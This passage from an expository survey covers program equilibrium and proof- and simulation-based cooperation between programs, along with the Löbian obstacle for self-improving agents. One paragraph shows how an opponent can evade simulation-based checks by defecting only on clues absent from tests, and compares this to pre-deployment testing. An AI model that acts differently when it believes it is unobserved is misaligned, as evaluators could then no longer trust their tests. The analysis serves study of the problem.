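| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. |

Line 1 is true by logic alone, and line 2 follows from it by the first two rules for □. Line 3 is the assumption about how the members decide. Lines 2 and 3 give line 4. Line 5 follows because PA proves line 4. Lines 3 and 5 give the conclusion.

Critch compares these 6 lines with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. A group whose members look for proofs that the others cooperate can also succeed, but the proof is longer because it involves what each member can prove about what the others can prove.

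The shorter proof does not make the programs cooperate more often. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it proves x, so a member of Critch's group cooperates exactly when PA proves that everyone will. If PA is sound, the member therefore cannot be exploited. Payor's lemma may be more useful for agents that assign probabilities to statements instead of proving them. An earlier result seemed to rule out a version of FairBot's cooperation for such agents. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a post from March 2023, proves a probabilistic version of the lemma, although its author had not yet confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable.

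### Can a controller trust an agent that it builds?

A controller that builds its own agent knows the agent's code and can give it the controller's objective. But, as Mallah noted, the controller can reason about a more intelligent successor only in general terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper on self-improving agents by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the *Vingean principle*. It explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

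*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a design that seems well suited to such general reasoning. The agent has a safe fallback action and a part it does not fully trust, which suggests better actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is missing or wrong. A route planner like this might reuse yesterday's routes unless it has a proof that a new plan is at least as good.

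Now suppose that this planner considers replacing itself with a faster successor of the same design, which uses the same fallback plan and the same formal system. Let φ(a) be the statement that plan a is at least as good as the fallback. The planner would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor either uses the fallback or has found a proof of φ(a) for the plan a that it uses.
2. For every plan a, if φ(a) is provable, then φ(a) is true.
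3. The plan that the successor uses is therefore at least as good as the fallback.

The planner can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot prove line 2. By Löb's theorem, its formal system can prove □φ(a) → φ(a) only when it can also prove φ(a). To prove line 2 for every plan, it would have to prove that every plan, including one that leaves all the parcels in the depot, is at least as good as the fallback. A sound system cannot prove this unless the fallback is the worst plan.

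Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. It arises when the planner has to approve the successor before knowing which plans the successor will choose. The planner can still check a particular plan by verifying the successor's proof for it.

The same theorem lets FairBots cooperate because a proof that they cooperate causes them to do so. If PA proves φ, the statement that two FairBots cooperate, they find the proof and cooperate, so PA can establish □φ → φ from their code alone. But a proof that a route is punctual does not affect the traffic, so the planner would have to know that the formal system is right about the world, which the successor's code does not show.

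### Attempts to get round the obstacle

The simplest idea is to add line 2 to the system as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, the new system proves φ(a) for every plan and is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its unchanged successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Since the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that it can safely wait. Its successors reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, which is called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting by this argument, so it presses the button. A good solution has to let agents trust their successors without causing this paradox.

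Another approach is to give each successor a weaker system. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus an axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But each successor can prove less than the agent it replaces, and after seven replacements the agents reach T₀ and cannot justify another replacement by this method.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound formal systems in which each system can prove that the next is sound, but only for certain statements. An example is "at every time t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", which a computer could check for any particular t. Fallenstein and Soares showed that agents can express some comparisons of long-term payoffs in this form, so they can justify an unlimited number of replacements. They called this result more promising but still regarded the general problem as open.

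They also applied their analysis to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. It runs into the Löbian obstacle if the new version uses the same formal system. It can also have trouble proving that a change is better than staying as it is, because it cannot prove that its own system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine could accept any proposed action, including by luck the best one, so it cannot rule out that leaving itself unchanged would turn out best.

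*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether the planner needs to prove that its successor's proof system is sound. An agent cannot prove its own system sound either, yet it acts on what that system proves. This objection suggests that the standard of proof is too strict, but it does not supply a safe replacement, and the procrastination paradox shows that simply trusting the successor can go wrong.

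Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real agents to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They used proofs because, according to MIRI, proofs were the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor in general terms. Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities, but that alone does not make such agents trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares mention one probabilistic system that runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

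In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for positive results about agents that maximise expected payoff. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They first consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if payoffs depend only on its actions, not on how its code produces them. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

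An agent that chooses each action separately does face this problem, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again and gets $5. It would therefore have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues proved that the agent has no such reason if it never faces such coordination problems, but they called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then looked for weaker ones. They presented all their results as preliminary sketches.

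A more practical proposal, from Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, is to require every self-modification to carry a proof. This lets us prove properties of a system even though it can rewrite itself. Amin argues that the idea is worth revisiting partly because of advances in program verification and language models. A checker can verify a proof about one particular change without trusting whoever wrote it. But the Löbian obstacle returns if the change replaces the checker with an equally strong one, and the old checker has to approve in advance everything the new one will accept.

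## Does proof-based cooperation survive limits on computing?

FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, may search through infinitely many proofs. A program that has to act must limit its search, for example to proofs of at most k characters, and have a default action if it finds no proof.

The result about two FairBots does not automatically apply to programs with such a limit, because it shows that a proof of their cooperation exists but not how long the proof is. Raising k until the proof fits might not work, because the limit is part of the program. Two FairBots with a higher limit are different programs, so their cooperation requires a new proof, which could be even longer.

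A failed search also reveals little about the opponent. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for a proof, in at most 10 characters, that DefectBot will defect. DefectBot always defects, but the search fails because no proof of this is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would succeed. The failure shows only that there is no proof within the limit, not that the opponent will cooperate. It also doesn't supply a proof that the search failed, which another program might need.

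### A version of Löb's theorem with limits

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. A later version appeared in a journal in 2019. He measured length in characters because a proof of three lines could contain a line too long for any computer. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about programs with the limit k. In its simplest form, the theorem states:

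If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then it proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with the limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the condition holds. Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate.

The theorem works because the written form of k grows very slowly. In binary, a billion has 30 digits, and doubling it adds only one. A proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. To use this, choose a smaller limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k. Then construct a sentence ψ(k) that means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true". The argument has five steps, all for large k:

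1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can also prove that this proof exists, and the two proofs together yield a proof of p(k).
2. The proof of p(k) has at most k characters, so p(k) is true by assumption.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish what ψ(k) claims, so ψ(k) is true. They form a single proof that covers every large k.
4. Applied to a particular k, this proof is only about log k characters longer, so it fits within g(k).
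5. By steps 1 and 2, p(k) is true.

The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write k in about log k characters and use abbreviations. Step 1 also requires that the system can check its own proofs, with each check not too much longer than the proof itself. Critch expected that in practical systems, the check would be longer by only a constant factor. The programs could then limit their search to proofs far shorter than k characters, as long as that limit grows faster than any multiple of log k.

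Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for one proof system. If a proof has ℓ symbols, the system can verify that it exists with a second proof whose length grows at most like ℓ¹⁶. This is enough for the theorem, because the argument only checks proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of log k. However, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², so a bound of this kind doesn't show that programs with practical limits cooperate. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. As a first step, he suggests running the search for two simple programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

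Critch also proved that two different programs can cooperate when their limits, m and n, differ. Each program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. The search covers proofs up to the program's own limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's text. For any two programs of this kind, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever m and n are both above it. The allowance matters because a proof about an opponent with the limit m has to mention m. If writing m takes a million characters, a proof of up to 1,000 characters is too short to state that the opponent cooperates.

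### Programs with opposite defaults

Critch and colleagues compare two programs that differ in what they do without a proof:

- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. It is essentially FairBot with a limit.
- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

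If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, and CupodBot never exploits an opponent.

CupodBot cooperates by default, yet two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, just as two programs with the same rule and unlimited searches do. The bounded theorem applies with "two CupodBots defect" as p(k), because a short proof of this would make both defect. They get 0 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each.

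Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty how DupocBot would act against itself, and around 95% predicted that it would defect. The most common reason they gave was that the proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The sentence ψ(k) avoids this regress by referring to itself.

The theorem also applies to some more complicated rules. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k, because a proof that both cooperate needs only a few more characters to prove the implication. CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot for the same reason. Another program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. With q = 0.9 and a large k, two copies of this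 program both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

DIMCID is meant to pre-empt exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once k is large enough, contradicting Critch and colleagues' statement that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore nearly a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

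### Institutions that read each other's rules

Critch and colleagues think that organisations could cooperate in the same way as two DupocBots. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Their representatives inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, then sign a statement that both companies will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Members of each company read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves. The statement becomes true because of the policies the companies already have, even though it isn't a contract and provides no means of enforcement.

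Companies can also resemble CupodBot if they cooperate only because they know too little about each other to predict defection. When they open their records, a prediction of defection could come true in the same way. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions consider adopting policies like DupocBot's before they reveal their inner workings.

The theorem doesn't prove that this would work for real companies. It applies to reasoners that follow their rule exactly and can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources these require. If managers only tend to follow the policy, the signed statement is no more reliable than they are. It would also be hard to confirm the effect from past events. Critch and colleagues mention currency crises as a possible example of self-fulfilling predictions, but they also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that such crises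 are very difficult to distinguish from ones that reasonable worries had made inevitable.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Each search can succeed or fail, so there are four possibilities.

| Searches that succeed | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Cooperates | Defects |
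| Only DupocBot's | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Only CupodBot's | Defects | Defects |
| Neither | Defects | Cooperates |

A sound proof system rules out the first row, because DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates when it actually defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the last row is correct, but they couldn't use symmetry to prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that their searches should succeed or fail together, but both use the same proof checker, which might not treat cooperation and defection symmetrically.

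Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a proof system that does. It adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action. It also adds an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which, and a second axiom that is the same but with the symbols exchanged.

If we exchange the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system, the result is still a proof. The rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears, the axioms of arithmetic contain neither symbol, and the exchange turns each of the two extra axioms into the other. The new proof is as long as the original because every symbol counts equally toward the length.

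The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot. It also turns the statement DupocBot tries to prove, "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", into the statement CupodBot tries to prove, "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". If either statement has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other. These statements have to name the programs, and if the names were ordinary code numbers, exchanging the action symbols would leave them unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore constructed names that contain the action symbols, so that the exchange turns each program's name into the other's.

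The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, which rules out the second and third rows and leaves only the last. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This is true for every k, not only large ones.

The result depends on the choice of proof system. In a system that treats the actions differently, one search might succeed while the other fails. The argument would then rule out neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection.

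### Outcomes that remain undecided

In the match above, we can tell that both searches fail without either program having to prove it. Other matches depend on whether a program can prove that its opponent's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent has exactly CupodBot's text, and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot's text is different, so CupodTrollBot cannot prove this and cooperates.

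To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. We know it fails because we assume the proof system is sound, but proofs in the system cannot use this assumption. If the system contained a short contradiction, it could quickly prove anything, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if DupocBot's search succeeds, the system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of up to about k symbols.

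For any given k, the system can prove this by checking every possible proof of that length, but the resulting proof may be far longer than k symbols. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof of about k symbols exists. If DupocBot can find the proof it needs within its limit, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it can't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. The outcome is uncertain because both programs have the same limit. If DupocBot's limit were sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's, it would find the long proof and cooperate.

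A program called AntiBot shows that no general rule can guarantee a short enough proof. When it plays against its own copy, it searches for a proof, within a length limit, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain a proof that short, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making it false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If the system could always prove within the same limit what a program does after a failed search, it would have a short proof that AntiBot defects, which is impossible.

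Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs and showed that the other 9 depend on questions of this kind. Where they needed a definite outcome for those 9, they assumed that no proof of failure fits within the limit, then repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption.

Limits therefore affect PrudentBot more than FairBot. To check how its opponent treats DefectBot, PrudentBot may have to prove that the opponent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that makes this check without a stronger proof system and with the same limit as its other check. This version still defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself is undecided.

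A similar difficulty arises in games with a third action that is more harmful than defection. Critch and colleagues would like a program that first tries to prove mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and chooses the third action only if both searches fail. They don't know how to apply the bounded theorem to the second search, which has to take into account that the first one failed.

### What a computer has checked

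Duclaux and colleagues translated their proofs into Lean. The translation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on how long a proof becomes when the system checks it. The researchers designed the definitions and the main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, verified every step, so readers don't have to trust the language models.

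If Lean's kernel works correctly, the theorems follow from the definitions, but the kernel can't check whether the definitions describe what the researchers intended. Readers still have to examine ten definitions, including those that specify what a program is, how it runs and how to measure a proof. They also have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic. For example, the argument about DupocBot and CupodBot relies on counting every symbol equally towards a proof's length. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from this measure, but not that a practical program would use it.

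Lean checked theorems about what the programs' searches would find. It didn't run the searches themselves, which would take far too long. Many of these theorems apply only when k is large enough, and they don't specify how large.

### Can a program afford the search?

The simplest version of DupocBot goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, which would take 10⁹¹ seconds to check at a billion per second. Oesterheld raised this objection and argued that programs can cooperate more efficiently by simulating each other.

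Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two DupocBots begin their search with the proof that they cooperate, they find it immediately. Someone has to write this proof once, but the programs can check it themselves, so they don't have to trust its author. For opponents that are not copies, programs could use the search methods of existing proof software, which concentrate on promising steps. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots of this kind could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They left open how far the programs could differ before the search became too slow.

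This reply covers only searches that succeed. DupocBot defects only after its search has failed, so against DefectBot it would still have to check every string. A practical version would have to stop earlier. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for more efficient search methods too, but the theorem assumes that the programs find any proof within the limit. If a program can miss some of these proofs, its cooperation with its own copy needs a separate proof.

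The opponent's designer can make the search easier by writing clear code or attaching a proof. Designers have a reason to do this, because DupocBot defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse. This works for small programs written with proofs in mind, but if nobody can prove that a particular neural network will cooperate, DupocBot defects against it even if it would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models, and expect tools for analysing a network's internal computations to help close it.

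## Can simulation do the work of proof?

Even if nobody can prove what a neural network will do, another program can run it and check its output. The simplest design is a program that simulates its opponent playing against it, then copies the move the opponent makes. This works if only one player does it, but two such programs would keep simulating each other and never act.

### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

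Oesterheld avoids the endless loop with a program called *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε is a small probability. It has two rules:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and do what it does.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so a chain has 1/ε = 20 runs on average, counting the first. Some chains are much longer, but the probability that a chain never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

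Now suppose that the opponent is a different program, which cooperates with probability p against ε-grounded FairBot. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the standard payoffs, the opponent expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

The opponent's expected payoff rises with p whenever ε is below two thirds, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.05, it gets 2 if it always cooperates and 0.15 if it always defects. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

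Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot, it cooperates 5% of the time and loses an average of 0.05. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01, but two such programs then need an average of 100 runs instead of 20.

Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The first rule corresponds to the first round, and each simulation supplies a "previous move". The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single encounter, but only strategies that look only at the opponent's last move. It doesn't work for a strategy that defects forever after a single defection, because that requires remembering more than the last move.

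### Why a third player causes trouble

With two opponents, the program would have to simulate both. At ε = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new runs on average, those would start 3.61, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that such programs usually never stop. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if the program cooperates outright or if both of its simulations finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

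For ε below ½, the probability of finishing is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is only about 5% here.

In some games, the program can instead pick one opponent at random and copy it. One example is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and a defector keeps 2. If one player defects in a share q of cases, each of the others defects about 0.9q of the time at ε = 0.05. That player gains an average of q from its own defections but loses about 1.8q from the others', so it would do better to always cooperate.

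This fails when a punishment has to target a particular player. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 of that player's payoff to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be responding to seeing player 3 defect in its own simulation, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

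### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program choose the random numbers that its simulations receive. All the programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which could come from a public source. Each program finds the first number below ε, and that number's position in the list determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. The program then reconstructs the earlier rounds by running every program, including itself, on shortened lists.

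For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below 0.05 is the fourth, so the real programs are in round 4.

| Round | First number on the list | Earlier rounds the programs know about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.02 | None |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 (simulated) | 0.31 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62 | 1, 2 and 3 |

All the simulations stop, because each one uses a shorter list than the program that started it. A simulated program receives only its own shortened list, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. Since every program starts from the same list, they all reconstruct the same history. If player 2 defects in round 2 and player 3 only in round 3, player 1 can identify player 2 as the first to defect.

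Cooper and colleagues used this method to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If ε is small enough, every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax value can be an equilibrium. This includes outcomes in which the players coordinate on a shared random result, such as a coin toss that decides who uses a machine first.

The programs have to store their results to avoid repeating the same simulations. With three players, a program in round 20 would otherwise run 4¹⁹ − 1 simulations (about 275 billion), of which only 57 are different. The average running time is infinite without storage, but storage keeps it manageable as long as ε isn't too small.

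The method also requires agreement on the list and on ε. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that programs with slightly different values of ε still stop, but their interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers. This is awkward if a player needs to choose a password, because the other players can work out a password based on the public list, and the programs would then have to deter them from using it.

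DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) had also made programs with several opponents stop simulating at the same depth. The programs consult a shared random device that has access to the depth of each simulation.

### What private randomness makes impossible

Cooper and colleagues use a story about three pirates to show why the shared list matters. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one pirate can't enforce this split alone.

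With a shared list, pirates 2 and 3 see the same defection by pirate 1 and both hire the lawyer, so pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10. If each program has its own private list instead, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability ¾, based on a number far enough down the list that it stays the same in all the simulations run by any one program. Pirates 2 and 3 then each see pirate 1 defect with probability ¾, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. The probability that both hire the lawyer is therefore 9/16.

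| Pirate 1's real action | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | ¾ | 14 × 7/16 + 9 × 9/16 ≈ 11.19 |
| Cooperates | ¼ | 10 × 7/16 + 9 × 9/16 ≈ 9.44 |

Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, which is more than it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can make full cooperation among the pirates an equilibrium. The proof assumes that no program punishes the others by running forever. Roughly, pirates 1 and 2 can each deter the other only by usually running the deeper simulation, and they can't both do that.

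Private randomness is enough if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and of the game with the transfers. If player 2 defects with probability q in the game with the transfers, it gains 5q, but the other two players' punishments lower its payoff by at least 6q(1 − ε) on average. It doesn't matter whether both punish at the same time, so player 2 loses by defecting if ε is below one sixth.

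Players can also reach some further outcomes by submitting different kinds of program. Suppose that player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can keep all of it or return $4. Without shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues' round-based programs can't make sending and returning an equilibrium. But player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4, while player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times. If player 2's program kept everything with probability g, player 2 would expect

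(1 − g)²(2 + 4g),

which is highest at g = 0. A single simulation would not be enough, because (1 − g)(2 + 4g) is highest at g = ¼.

### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that simulates the whole encounter and shows the result to both agents before they act. One simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents that have watched it know their own choice is real and defect. The device therefore also shows simulations to the simulated agents, and so on, with a 1% chance each time that it doesn't run the simulation. The agents know how many simulations they have watched, but not whether they are in one themselves.

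Kovarik and colleagues proved that this gives the same expected payoffs as a repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round and reality as the last. Suppose the device agrees to simulate with probability s each time. Only the last round's payoff counts, and round k is the last with probability sᵏ⁻¹(1 − s). In a repeated game that continues with probability s after each round, every round's payoff counts, but the players reach round k with probability sᵏ⁻¹. The weights on each round's payoff differ only by the constant factor 1 − s, so the same strategies are equilibria in both games.

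For example, both agents can cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect. This gives each of them 2. An agent that defects has only a 1% chance of being real and getting 3. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the real agents see its defection, defect too, and get 0. Defecting is therefore worth only 0.03 on average.

Agents at every level must be unsure whether they are real or simulated. If they know that the device runs at most 100 simulations, those that have watched 100 know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that have watched 99 expect this and have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies down to agents that have watched none.

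The equivalence also allows unfair equilibria. For instance, one agent might have to accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues think people will use such a device only if they all expect to gain, because each has to hand over an agent that the device can run.

### Do the two kinds of program cooperate?

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked what happens if one player relies on simulation and the other on proof. Let D be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, and E the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot. PA can prove each of these lines:

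1. □E → D, by the definition of DupocBot.
2. D → E, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
3. □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. E, by Löb's theorem.

DupocBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. This argument leaves out limits on proof length, which Oesterheld thought mattered little here. The chain of simulations is short because DupocBot doesn't simulate anything, but ε-grounded FairBot usually has to run DupocBot's whole proof search.

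CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot does not, because it cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. Relaxing this requirement to defecting against DefectBot at least 90% of the time fixes the problem. Oesterheld showed that any two of these four programs, with PrudentBot changed in this way, cooperate and form an equilibrium, so the players don't have to agree on a method in advance. CliqueBot still defects against all four.

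### Simulation compared with proof

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof because it is easy to implement and also works on programs that are hard to interpret. It treats two opponents alike if they behave alike, even if the code of one is too tangled for a proof search. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an undated forum post, also describes simulation as more intuitive than proving what an arbitrary program will do, but mentions that it can take a long time to run.

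Filan also finds simulation wasteful. A smaller ε means more runs that just copy one another, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate does not get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replies that a program could detect when its opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot and skip the intermediate runs.

Barasz and colleagues argue that proof doesn't depend on the details of the opponent's code and can't be exploited. Proof-based programs can also do some things that are hard to do by simulation. For example, PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, while the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it. Ideally, a program would check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. But running the opponent against a program that always defects doesn't test this, because the opponent would be reading different code.

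Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. The opponent's designer might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, a player that defects against CooperateBot gets 3 half the time. If the second program's defection leaves it with 0 the other half, it averages at most 1.5, while a player that cooperates with both gets 2. But Oesterheld would try to exploit programs like CooperateBot in a tournament with many careless entrants.

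In 2022, Oesterheld noted that neither approach could reproduce Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Cooper and colleagues have since nearly reproduced it using simulation and shared randomness.

Simulation, like testing before deployment, is less reliable if the opponent can tell when an encounter is real. Suppose an opponent of ε-grounded FairBot defects only when it sees a clue that never appears in simulations, and the clue appears in a fraction r of real encounters. ε-grounded FairBot then always cooperates, and the opponent gets 2 + r on average. A program that relies on proof doesn't put its opponent in an artificial situation, but its proof has to cover what the opponent does when it sees the clue.

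In the program game, a program receives only code and perhaps random numbers, so a simulation can match reality exactly. Kovarik and colleagues give a similar example in which Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 of their money. Each submits a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and outputs an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, the programs can't tell which run determines the real donation. But if the programs had to make the payments themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that simulating an agent gets sharply harder the more it interacts with the real world.

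## What makes a commitment in code binding, and who gains from it?

The donation example works only if Cecile's computer runs exactly the programs that Alice and Bob submitted. All results on mutual transparency likewise assume that the code a player reads is the code that runs, and that nobody can change it afterwards. If the first assumption fails, a player can show its opponent CliqueBot, run a program that always defects, and get 3. If the second fails, the player can submit CliqueBot honestly and replace it once the opponent's program has decided to cooperate.

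### What can hold a program in place

Some processors have a protected area designed to stop even the computer's owner from tampering with it. When a program starts there, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code, a short number that would almost certainly change if a single character did. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The other player computes the fingerprint of the code it has read and checks that the two match. This process, called *remote attestation*, fails if somebody obtains the key. In 2018, researchers used a new attack called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors, which would have let them sign false reports about any program. Intel released updates to fix the flaw.

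Attestation also covers only what happens inside the processor. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) illustrates this with two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Even if a robot's program verifiably outputs "cooperate", its arm may press the "defect" button.

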